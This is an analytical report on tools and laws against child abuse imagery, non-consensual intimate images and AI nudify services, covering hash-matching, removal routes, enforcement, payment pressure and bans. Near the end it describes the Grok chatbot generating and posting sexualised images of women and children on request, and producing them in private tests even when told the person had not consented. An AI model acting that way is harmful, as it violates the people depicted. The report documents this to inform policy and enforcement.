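Suppose the classifier were tested on 20,000 images, half of which showed abuse. It would correctly flag 8,000 images and wrongly flag about eight of the 10,000 innocent ones, or 0.08%. Then suppose a platform received a million images, of which 100 were new abuse images. With the same error rates, the classifier would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 800 innocent images, so about ten out of every eleven flags would be wrong.

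Those 880 flags are still useful if trained staff review them, since checking 880 images is much easier than checking a million. Confirmed images can then go onto the hash lists. Harm can follow if a company acts on a flag too quickly or a reviewer lacks context. In 2021, Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son's groin for a doctor. Police cleared the father, but Google did not restore his account.

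Hash-matching would not have flagged those photographs, because they were new. The difference between known and new images is central to the dispute over scanning in Europe. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. According to the cable, at least nine EU countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children in order to abuse them). Parliament wants to allow searches for known images only. It also insists that searches target specific users and that a judge approve them first, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Negotiators have scheduled another meeting for 8 December 2026.

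### Encrypted apps and sites that don't take part

An app with end-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company's server never has a readable image to hash. The exemption the EU restored in July runs until April 2028 and leaves out encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

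The IWF calls encrypted services hotspots for sharing abuse images and wants apps to check each image against the list before encrypting it. Supporters of this method, known as client-side scanning, argue that the company would learn nothing about messages that don't match. A group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that the method amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Apple announced a version that year for photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, then abandoned it in 2022 after strong opposition. The Commission's original EU proposal also covered encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally dropped them. For now, companies mostly have to rely on recipients to report what they receive.

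Hash-matching also can't find images on sites that refuse to scan. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the companies' reports. A company that reports nothing may have nothing to report or may not be looking. Britain is trying to change this through its Online Safety Act, whose codes now require services to use hash-matching.

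A site that exists to distribute abuse images is unlikely to check them voluntarily. For such sites, the IWF gives internet providers a list of web addresses to block while it tries to get the pages removed. The list covered 260,699 addresses in 2025 and grew by about 1,200 a day. Pressure on banks hurt sellers of counterfeit software, but it can achieve less here because only about 5% of the pages were commercial. The IWF found card payments on 148 of those, compared with 1,002 that took cryptocurrency.

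### False reports, surveillance and control of the list

An error by an analyst can do more damage than an accidental match, because every company using the list repeats it. Age is especially hard to judge. The IWF says that images of 16- and 17-year-olds are widespread, but its analysts must be certain that the person is under 18 before they can ask for removal, and they often depend on police records of identified victims to confirm it. Repeated review reduces the risk of a wrong entry, but it also misses some real victims who look like adults.

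Critics also object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. The IWF replies that matching known images preserves privacy, since the software only checks whether an image's hash is on the list and doesn't interpret the picture. This is a good answer for hash-matching on a public platform. It is weaker for private messages, where people may object to any automatic check, and it doesn't apply to classifiers, which have to assess what every picture shows.

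Another worry is that governments will add other things to the list. Users can't inspect the list, because the codes don't reveal the pictures and the pictures are illegal to view. A government could use the same software to find everyone who had shared a particular protest photograph. The technique has already spread beyond child abuse images. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist propaganda.

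PhotoDNA's licence forbids such uses, and Apple's abandoned plan would have accepted only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. The terrorist hashes went into a separate database, so they are not evidence that anyone has corrupted the child abuse lists. But a licence can't restrain a government that uses different software. The safeguards depend on who controls the list and whether outsiders can audit it, and they matter more if the law makes scanning compulsory.

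### Why American law doesn't require scanning

In the United States, compulsory scanning could make it harder to convict offenders. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A company that chooses to scan its users' files can therefore give the results to police. If Congress ordered the scanning, a court might decide that the company was acting for the government and had searched millions of people without a warrant. Judges could then exclude the images from trials. Federal law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report abuse material they know about without requiring them to look for it.

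Supporters of requiring hash-matching can reply by comparing it to a drug-sniffing dog. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed police to use one during a lawful traffic stop without any suspicion of drugs, partly because the dog's alert reveals only contraband. A match with a carefully checked list also reveals only an illegal image. The comparison is much weaker for classifiers, because they sometimes flag legal family photographs.

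Even voluntary scanning can cause legal problems. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google had reported on the basis of hash matches, because no one at Google had viewed them. Two other appeals courts had already accepted similar searches without a warrant. A company can reduce the risk by having an employee view each file before reporting it, since police may generally repeat a search a private party has already made. But the employee then has to look at the abuse, which hashing was partly meant to prevent.

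## Intimate images: removal at the victim's request

Removing non-consensual intimate images (NCII) usually starts with the victim, who has to find the image and ask for its removal, because software can't tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication. The same nude photograph of an adult may be legal on one account and abusive on another. Platforms can block a known image of child abuse without a request, since nobody may legally share it. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that one in eight American adults has had intimate content shared without consent or faced threats to share it.

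### The routes open to one victim

Suppose Anna, who is 25 and lives in the United States, sent a nude selfie to her boyfriend. After they break up, he posts it on a social network. Someone copies it to a pornography site, and it starts to appear in search results for her name.

Anna could begin with StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the steps. She selects the photograph on her phone, which computes a hash and sends only the hash. She gets a case number and a PIN, which the service can't recover if she loses them. Participating platforms look for matches and remove any that break their own rules on intimate images. They repeat the search periodically, so they can also find copies posted later. Anna could also have used the service before the picture appeared online, for instance if her boyfriend had threatened to post it.

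StopNCII works only on platforms that take part. By the time Bluesky joined in late 2025, the service was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That figure counts images victims submitted, not copies platforms found. O'Brien reports in *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery* that Google agreed to use StopNCII's hashes in its search engine later than much of the industry. The victim also needs a copy of the picture to create a hash, and she may not have one if a colleague made a fake nude of her and shared it in a private chat.

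If Anna had been under 18 in the photograph, she would use NCMEC's *Take It Down* service instead, even though she is an adult now. The service is older than the American law of the same name, which governs her next option.

Victims can report the image to the social network. Since 19 May 2026, the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Before then, victims depended on each company's own policy. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims about reporting and found the process hostile, opaque and ineffective. The forms' categories were too narrow for complicated abuse, and platforms responded inconsistently. The sample is too small to show how often reports fail.

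Anna can also send a copyright notice. She owns the copyright because she took the selfie, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to act promptly on a valid notice. If her boyfriend had taken the photograph, he would normally own the copyright. The notice must include her full name and street address, and X (formerly Twitter) gives these details to whoever posted the image. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law serves victims badly because Congress designed it for copyright holders.

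A victim can ask Google to remove the image from results for her name. The page stays online, so anyone who has the address can still open it. Removing the search result helps most against employers or acquaintances who look her up, and much less against people who already visit the site.

If a platform leaves the image up for more than 48 hours, Anna can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how. The agency can penalise the platform, but it doesn't take the picture down itself.

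| Route | What Anna needs | Time to removal | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash service | A copy of the image | No fixed limit | Sites that don't take part, and heavily edited copies |
| Platform report | Signature, location of the image, statement that she didn't consent, contact details | 48 hours under American law | Sites that ignore the law |
| Copyright notice | Ownership, full name, street address, link to the original | 13–25 hours in a test on X | Photographs taken by someone else |
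| Search request | The results she wants removed | Varies | The page itself |
| Complaint to the FTC | An earlier request that the platform didn't act on | No fixed limit | Individual images, except through pressure on the platform |

### What happened to 50 test images

In their 2024 audit, Li and colleagues compared copyright notices with ordinary reports of non-consensual nudity on X. They used AI to generate nude images of five women who don't exist, then checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five images. The researchers reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity. The reports were similar, apart from the legal statements that a copyright notice needs.

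| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20 hours | – |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

X was clearly able to remove these pictures within a day, because it did so whenever they were reported as copyright violations. Its policy banned non-consensual nudity, including sexual deepfakes, but no outside body enforced the ban. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's conclusion that legal pressure works but platform goodwill doesn't.

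The result is striking, but it comes from one platform and from posts that averaged only eight views in three weeks. X might have responded faster to an image that was spreading. It also removed all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals weren't 25 independent decisions. The nudity form required official identification, while the copyright form required a street address and a link to the original. The audit therefore compared two whole procedures and can't isolate the effect of the law.

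It also gives some support to people who worry about false requests, because X granted every copyright notice even though the notices used randomly generated addresses and the names of women who didn't exist.

X began directing users to new reporting tools when the removal duty took effect, according to the Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit, so it isn't known whether a nudity report on X now works as well as a copyright notice did in 2024.

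### The American removal duty

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content. It also covers any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images, even if users don't supply them. It exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mostly offer content they select themselves, even if readers can comment on it. Fake images count if a reasonable person couldn't tell them from a real picture of the individual. Publishing the images can also be a federal crime, but the duty to remove them doesn't depend on a prosecution.

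A valid request has four parts:

- a physical or electronic signature from the victim or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the victim believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual
- contact details.

Anna doesn't have to own the copyright or prove that she didn't consent. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove the image and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The requirement to remove copies could fix a problem that Li and colleagues noticed while preparing their audit. When they reported one copy of a picture on X, a second copy stayed up, even if the same account had posted both.

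It is less clear how hard a platform must look for copies, because the Act doesn't define "reasonable efforts". The word "known" could mean only copies that the company has already come across. In its guidance, the FTC takes the broader view that platforms must find duplicates without victims having to report each one. The law firm Orrick likewise tells platforms in its commentary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), that they must remove duplicates within the 48 hours. The duty is also limited to "identical" copies. If somebody crops Anna's photograph or adds a caption, a perceptual hash may still match it, but the Act doesn't clearly require the platform to remove the altered version.

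The FTC also recommends steps that the Act doesn't spell out. The FTC says platforms should give each request a tracking number and tell the victim whether they removed the image and, if not, why. They should also consider accepting requests from people without an account and sharing hashes with StopNCII and NCMEC so that other companies can block the same image.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the duty. The agency opened a complaints website on the day enforcement began (FTC, 2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. Violations should be easy to detect, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*. FTC staff can check whether a platform has published the required notice, and a single complaint can show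 that an image stayed up after a valid request.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 services between 12 and 19 May. Reporters found some way to report fake intimate images on all but one, Apple's App Store. On five, they found no way to do so without logging in, though two of those promised one by the deadline. A victim may not have an account on the site where her picture appears. Victims who use a search engine to find a reporting form may also see advertisements for paid services first.

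On 20 May, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (the number is from JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026)). The FTC (2026) told each operator that staff had found potential violations, including the lack of any removal process, and asked for a plan to comply within 48 hours. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. Even if every site complied, removal would achieve little, because customers may post the pictures on other sites, which a nudify site's removal process doesn't cover.

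By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently not published how many complaints it had received or announced a case against a platform under the removal duty. It was still explaining the law to the public, with a briefing for librarians that month (FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026)). Six months is a short time to investigate a large company, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that enforcement is weak. But it does mean the penalty is untested, and platforms may take it less seriously if that continues.

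Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to include victims' removal requests in their transparency reports. Useful figures would include how many requests platforms receive, how many they refuse and how long removal takes. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the 48-hour limit for removal has changed anything.

The FTC brought a related case in October against a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FTC (2026) alleged that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

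Paid removal can be worse for victims when the seller also profits from the images. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes firms known as "digital undertakers" that charged victims to delete images from file-sharing sites. A police investigation in 2018 found that many of these firms had secret links to the sites hosting the images, and the same people often owned or ran both. A free legal right to removal makes this business less attractive, but only on sites that obey the law.

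### Rules in Britain, the EU and Australia

Australia gives individual victims more direct help than the United States does. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, takes complaints and deals with the platform on the victim's behalf. It can order a platform, a web host or the person who posted an image to remove it, normally within 24 hours of the order, so the victim's total wait may be longer than a day.

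Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it, and sharing intimate images without consent is among the offences they must prioritise. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February 2026, the government announced plans to require removal within 48 hours. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has favoured prevention alongside removal. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre, Ofcom called StopNCII a "leading global example" of hash-matching that doesn't require platforms to view the images, in a 2025 consultation.

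The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removing reported images. Platforms must handle reports in a timely and careful way. If they remove an image, they must tell the person who posted it why and let that person complain. A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to give authorities the power to order the removal of intimate images, but they have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

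Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, reports that platforms remove more than 90% of the images it flags, and the Australian regulator has reported broadly similar success. Their trained staff know where to send a request and how to word it, so a victim acting alone might do worse.

The remaining 10% of pages can also cause more than 10% of the harm. Suppose a helpline finds Anna's picture on 100 pages and gets 90 removed. If the other ten are on a popular site for such images and receive half of all the views, removal cuts future views by only 50%. People can also repost the picture from the surviving pages. The published rate covers only the pages that the helpline reported, so it leaves out copies that nobody found or that appeared later.

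### False requests and missing appeals

The main objection to the American law is that people will use it to remove legal content. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, points out that requesters don't have to sign under penalty of perjury and face no penalty under the Act for a false request. The platform has 48 hours to work out who is asking, who is in the picture and whether that person consented. The Act also protects the platform from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be legal.

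These incentives favor removal. Suppose a platform is 95% sure that a request is false. If the FTC caught every wrongful refusal and imposed the full penalty, refusing would cost an average of about $2,650, while removing the post would cost almost nothing. The real risk is far lower, since the FTC hasn't announced a penalty against anyone. But checking a request takes staff time, so a company still has little reason to defend a stranger's post.

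Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the people most at risk include sex workers whose content is consensual, transgender people and critics of the government. She also expects enforcement to be politically uneven. President Trump strengthened these concerns when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

Part of the reply is that the duty applies only to intimate images, so a politician can't validly use it against a fully clothed satirical video. The protection for good-faith removal also applies only if the facts make unlawful publication apparent. These limits are a fairly good answer in principle, but they depend on platforms reading each request carefully, which the short deadline discourages.

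Another objection is that the person who posted the image has no right to respond. The DMCA lets users dispute a removal with a counter-notice, and the platform generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who requested the removal sues. If the same rule applied to intimate images, Anna's former boyfriend could put her picture back by filling in a form, and she would have to go to court to stop him. The EU's approach looks better suited to these cases because a platform can keep the image down while it considers the poster's complaint, then restore it if the original request was false. The American law doesn't prevent companies from doing this voluntarily.

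The duty to find copies is harder to apply to private messages. The Act exempts email but not messaging apps, and the FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers. But on an end-to-end encrypted app, the company can't search for copies. Miers calls the duty a "soft monitoring mandate", and on an encrypted app it could pressure the company to weaken the encryption or scan users' phones. The company could reply that it has made reasonable efforts and that copies it can't see are not "known". That seems the more natural reading of the text, but no court has confirmed it.

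Sites abroad can ignore removal rules, and the FTC would struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous operator with no American assets. Search engines can still make the page harder to find, and regulators in some countries can ask courts to order internet providers to block it. South Korea's experience suggests that expectations should be modest. Campaigners there won the closure of Soranet, a notorious site for secretly filmed images, and parliament then placed direct duties on online services. *My body is not your Porn* concludes that the closure was a symbolic victory that left the wider trade in place.

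### The harm that removal leaves

Platforms often remove an image after most of its viewers have already seen it. Li and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. If the rate at which people view Anna's picture halves every 12 hours, 94% of the views will have happened by 48 hours after posting. If she takes a day to discover the picture and the platform then uses its full 48 hours, 98% will have happened before it is removed. Removing it 12 hours after posting would have prevented half of the views.

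An old image on a pornography site may instead get a steady ten views a day because it ranks highly in searches for Anna's name. Removing it after four days rather than a year would prevent about 3,600 views. The 48-hour rule is therefore much more effective against lasting exposure than against a post that spreads quickly. Views are an imperfect measure of harm in both cases, since one view by her employer could do more damage than hundreds by strangers.

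When an image keeps being reposted, the time it takes to find each copy matters as much as the time it takes to remove it. Suppose a new copy of Anna's picture appears every week. If she finds each copy after two days and the platform takes three weeks to remove it, an average of 3.3 copies are online at any moment. If the platform takes two days instead, the average falls to 0.6. But if searching for the pictures is so distressing that she takes an average of 15 days to find each one, the average rises to 2.4, even though the platform meets its deadline every time.

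Under the Act, Li told Hindi, survivors still have to search for their own images, document them, submit removal requests and start again when a copy appears on another site. Hash-matching can do part of this for them on participating platforms.

Removal requests don't delete copies saved on people's phones, such as those kept by a former boyfriend or his friends. Indicator notes that many fake nudes also circulate in private groups through disappearing messages. The victim may therefore hear about a picture without ever being able to report it.

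In sextortion, the harm comes from the threat and can begin before any image is published. *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (Scripps News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that recent changes by technology companies had not stopped a surge in the blackmail of teenagers, which has sometimes been fatal. A teenager can submit a hash of the picture before the blackmailer's deadline, and participating platforms may then block the picture. The blackmailer can still send it directly to the teenager's family on an encrypted app.

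## Nudify apps: friction from platforms, payment firms and hosts

Removal requests deal with fake nudes that already exist. Campaigners, prosecutors and technology companies have also tried to reduce how many people make them, mostly by pressuring the nudify apps, websites and chatbots that generate the images. These services often charge a dollar or less per picture.

### Free models and easy websites

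Nudify services typically use open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, whose developers can't recall copies already downloaded. A small add-on called a LoRA adapter, trained on a handful of photographs, lets a model reproduce one person's face or body. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people since late 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) links a sharp rise in such models in August 2024 to the release of Flux that month.

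Running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, and many people evidently prefer a website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudify sites in March 2026, with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the winter. The number of people must be lower, because someone who visits three sites is probably counted three times. Nobody can count the people who make images at home, and pressure on websites and payment firms doesn't affect them.

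Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites the researchers include. The ten most popular sites in that study had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten leading nudify sites it selected. The larger figure includes face-swapping and image-editing sites that also have innocent uses, which may explain much of the gap.

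Income is even less certain. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40% of what those customers spent. That would mean the customers spent at least $6.5 million, but Matthew Patane of the research company Graphika couldn't verify the claim (Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*).

### What a nudify service depends on

Someone using a nudify model at home needs only the model and a computer, but a business selling the service also needs customers, a way to take payment and a web host.

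| Need | Evidence of dependence | Common response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites, and Vercel 28 | Move to another provider |
| Sign-in | Google's sign-in worked on 53 of 85 sites in 2025 | Use another kind of login |
| Payment | Square, Stripe and PayPal each appeared on 20 to 39 of the 181 sites, though some may not have worked | Cryptocurrency, sham shops, in-app currency |
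| Search ranking | 25% of visits to the top ten sites | Plant promotional pages on trusted websites |
| Advertising and social media | 6% of visits to the top ten sites | New accounts and vaguer wording |
| App stores | Over 50 apps on Google Play and nearly as many on Apple's store in January 2026 | Market the app as a photo editor |
| Model-sharing sites | About 34,000 models of real people on one site | Upload them elsewhere or use saved copies |

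The sign-in figure comes from Indicator. Most of the others come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

More than half of visits to the top ten sites were direct, not through a link or a search. Many visitors presumably knew the site already, so removing advertisements would not keep them away. Indicator found that advertisements on Meta's platforms mostly promote small services, while the largest rely on referrals from adult websites and on repeat customers. Blocking advertisements should therefore do more to stop new services from growing than to shrink established ones.

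Search engines bring nudify sites about four times as many visits as advertising and social media combined. Google promised in 2024 to remove these sites from its results or rank them lower, but research by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar, reported by The Fuller Project, found it lagging. In 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that a simple search on Google, Bing or Yahoo still produced links to nudify apps on the first page. Six leading AI chatbots refused to list such apps when researchers asked, which suggests that search companies could do more.

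Two companies host about three-quarters of nudify sites, but their leverage is limited because operators can quickly move to another host. Many operators also run several sites at once, so closing one address does little to stop them. Researchers who closely examined 28 sites found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator.

### Lawsuits against operators

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudify sites. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. City staff traced some of the anonymous operators by contacting the search and payment companies the operators used. By June 2025, ten sites had shut down. One operator, Briver, accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000, according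 to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that by February 2026 a second defendant had settled and 11 of the original sites had closed, "at least in California". A site that blocked only Californians would still be open to everyone else.

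Nobody seems to have measured where the closed sites' customers went. Visits to the ten sites that Indicator tracks rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. Visits to the main address of one of them, Clothoff, more than doubled to 1.98 million. Clothoff may have picked up customers from the closed sites, or its marketing may have improved. The lawsuit removed particular sites, but overall demand did not obviously fall.

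### Advertisements and app stores

Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a group of nudify apps, in June 2025 to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's rules already banned such ads. From 10 September to early December that year, Indicator still found at least 9,156 ads there for 11 nudify tools, or over 100 a day. Patane found four networks of Facebook pages advertising such tools between August 2025 and March 2026. They used suggestive wording instead of words like "undress", and some of the linked sites tried to show automated checkers a harmless page.

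These counts don't show how many advertisements there would have been without the lawsuit, and no published figure isolates its effect on CrushAI. But suing one advertiser didn't prevent others from advertising.

App stores have made more visible progress. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could undress women in photographs. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though some of that money presumably came from other uses. Both stores deleted most of them. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many nudify apps in March, but the same searches found none in June.

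A search for words like "nudify" misses apps that call themselves photo editors or face-swappers. In July, Chiu demanded that Apple remove eight more apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*. Making the obvious apps harder to find should still deter some casual users, such as a teenager who would download an app on impulse but wouldn't look for a website. Download figures from before and after the removals could test this, but nobody appears to have published any.

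### Payment pressure on Clothoff and Civitai

After PayPal banned Clothoff, the site sent customers' payments through fake shops that claimed to sell things like flowers and photography lessons. PayPal told CBS News that it closes these accounts when it finds them, but Clothoff often opens new ones. Other sites offer what looks like an ordinary card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency. One site with over a million monthly visitors recruits people to collect payments through their personal accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

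Friction from platforms, payment firms and hosts costs the operators money and probably puts off some customers. Research on counterfeit software found that brand owners hurt sellers by complaining about each new merchant account. The same persistence might work against nudify apps, but there is no comparable study of their payments.

Payment firms had more influence over Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, because it had a legitimate business to protect. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files there and found that 33,804, or 15%, imitated real people. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, but it still lost its card processor that month and turned to cryptocurrency. New laws on intimate images were also approaching, so payment pressure may not have been the only reason for the ban.

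About 5,000 of the banned models reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face, about 15% as many as the survey counted, so a newcomer would have had far fewer to choose from. But people were probably most likely to save and repost the popular ones, and copies downloaded before the ban still work. The ban made it harder to find a ready-made model of a particular person, although anyone with a few photographs could still train a new one.

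### Where activity went after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes. By November 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site closed in early May 2025, saying that it had lost data and that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider's decision.

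Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether deepfake activity had moved to three other forums. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened on each forum without the closure and the new law, they built a "synthetic control" from activity in its sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier trend.

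| Forum section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI images | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan section, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Two other sections of Site B showed no significant change.

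Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mostly moved activity elsewhere. Their data clearly show that activity did not fall across the board, but displacement can't easily explain the size of the increase. By their figures, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in total, or about 130 a week over seven years, while Sites A and B alone gained 840 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end, or the sites count posts very differently, most of the increase came from somewhere else.

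Better image generators are a likely cause. They would increase posts in an AI section more than in the comparison sections, with or without a closure. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, since activity on Site A began to rise in March, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. The study counts posts rather than views, so the loss of such a popular site could still have reduced how often people saw the videos.

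In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized 12 celebrity deepfake sites containing sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). It is too early to know whether the sites will return.

### Grok and the effect of a built-in tool

The largest known surge in sexualised deepfakes came from Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into the social network X. In late 2025, anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. It did the same with photographs of children. Musk joined in, asking Grok to put his head on a picture of an actor in a bikini, then replied "perfect", as Masnick (2026) recounts in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

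Two estimates of the scale appeared in January. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to all 4.6 million from an 11-day period. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented.

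xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tracked public posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found 428,000 between November and the start of April. More than half came between the end of December and 11 January, which works out at over 100,000 a week. There were about 33,000 in all of February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Some pictures from December were still on X in late March.

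The safeguards were much weaker in private. When Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues just after the restrictions, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. It often did so even when they said the person hadn't consented. On X, Patane saw Grok recommend and link to nudify sites when users asked which app had made a picture.

Nudify sites with free trials were available throughout, so the surge can't have been due to a new capability. Grok removed the need to find a site, pay for it and post the result. It also gave harassers an audience that included the victim. After X restricted this use, weekly requests fell by over 90%. News coverage and the novelty faded at the same time, and some users will have moved to private tools, so the drop isn't a clean measure of the restrictions' effect. It still suggests that many people who will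 abuse a readily available tool won't make much effort to find another.

xAI could add these restrictions because, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, it runs Grok on its own servers.

### Banning the tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudify tools and imposes a 48-hour deadline for removing reported intimate images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says the Act's effectiveness remains to be seen. Shortly before the Act passed, 163 of the 181 nudify sites were accessible from Britain. Researchers could identify only 14 companies behind the sites in their sample, and none operated solely from a country with transparent ownership rules.

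EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to add AI systems that make intimate images without consent to the AI Act's list of banned practices. Companies had until 2 December to comply, so there is no evidence yet of the ban's effect. The European Commission had already opened an investigation into X over Grok in January.

Minnesota passed the first American ban on nudify apps in May 2026, by 197 votes to 1. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Victims can sue, and companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use (MPR News, 2026).

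xAI sued in late July, days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend it on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge didn't decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On 2 October, an appeals court blocked enforcement while xAI appeals, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

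Critics object on free-speech grounds that the law bans far more than abusive nudes. xAI argues that the law could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, and that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion (TechSpot). Masnick adds that the definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and that the ban applies even if the person in the picture consents.

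Courts generally uphold a law that restricts speech based on its content only if the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, contrasts the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it applied only to intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism and medical treatment.

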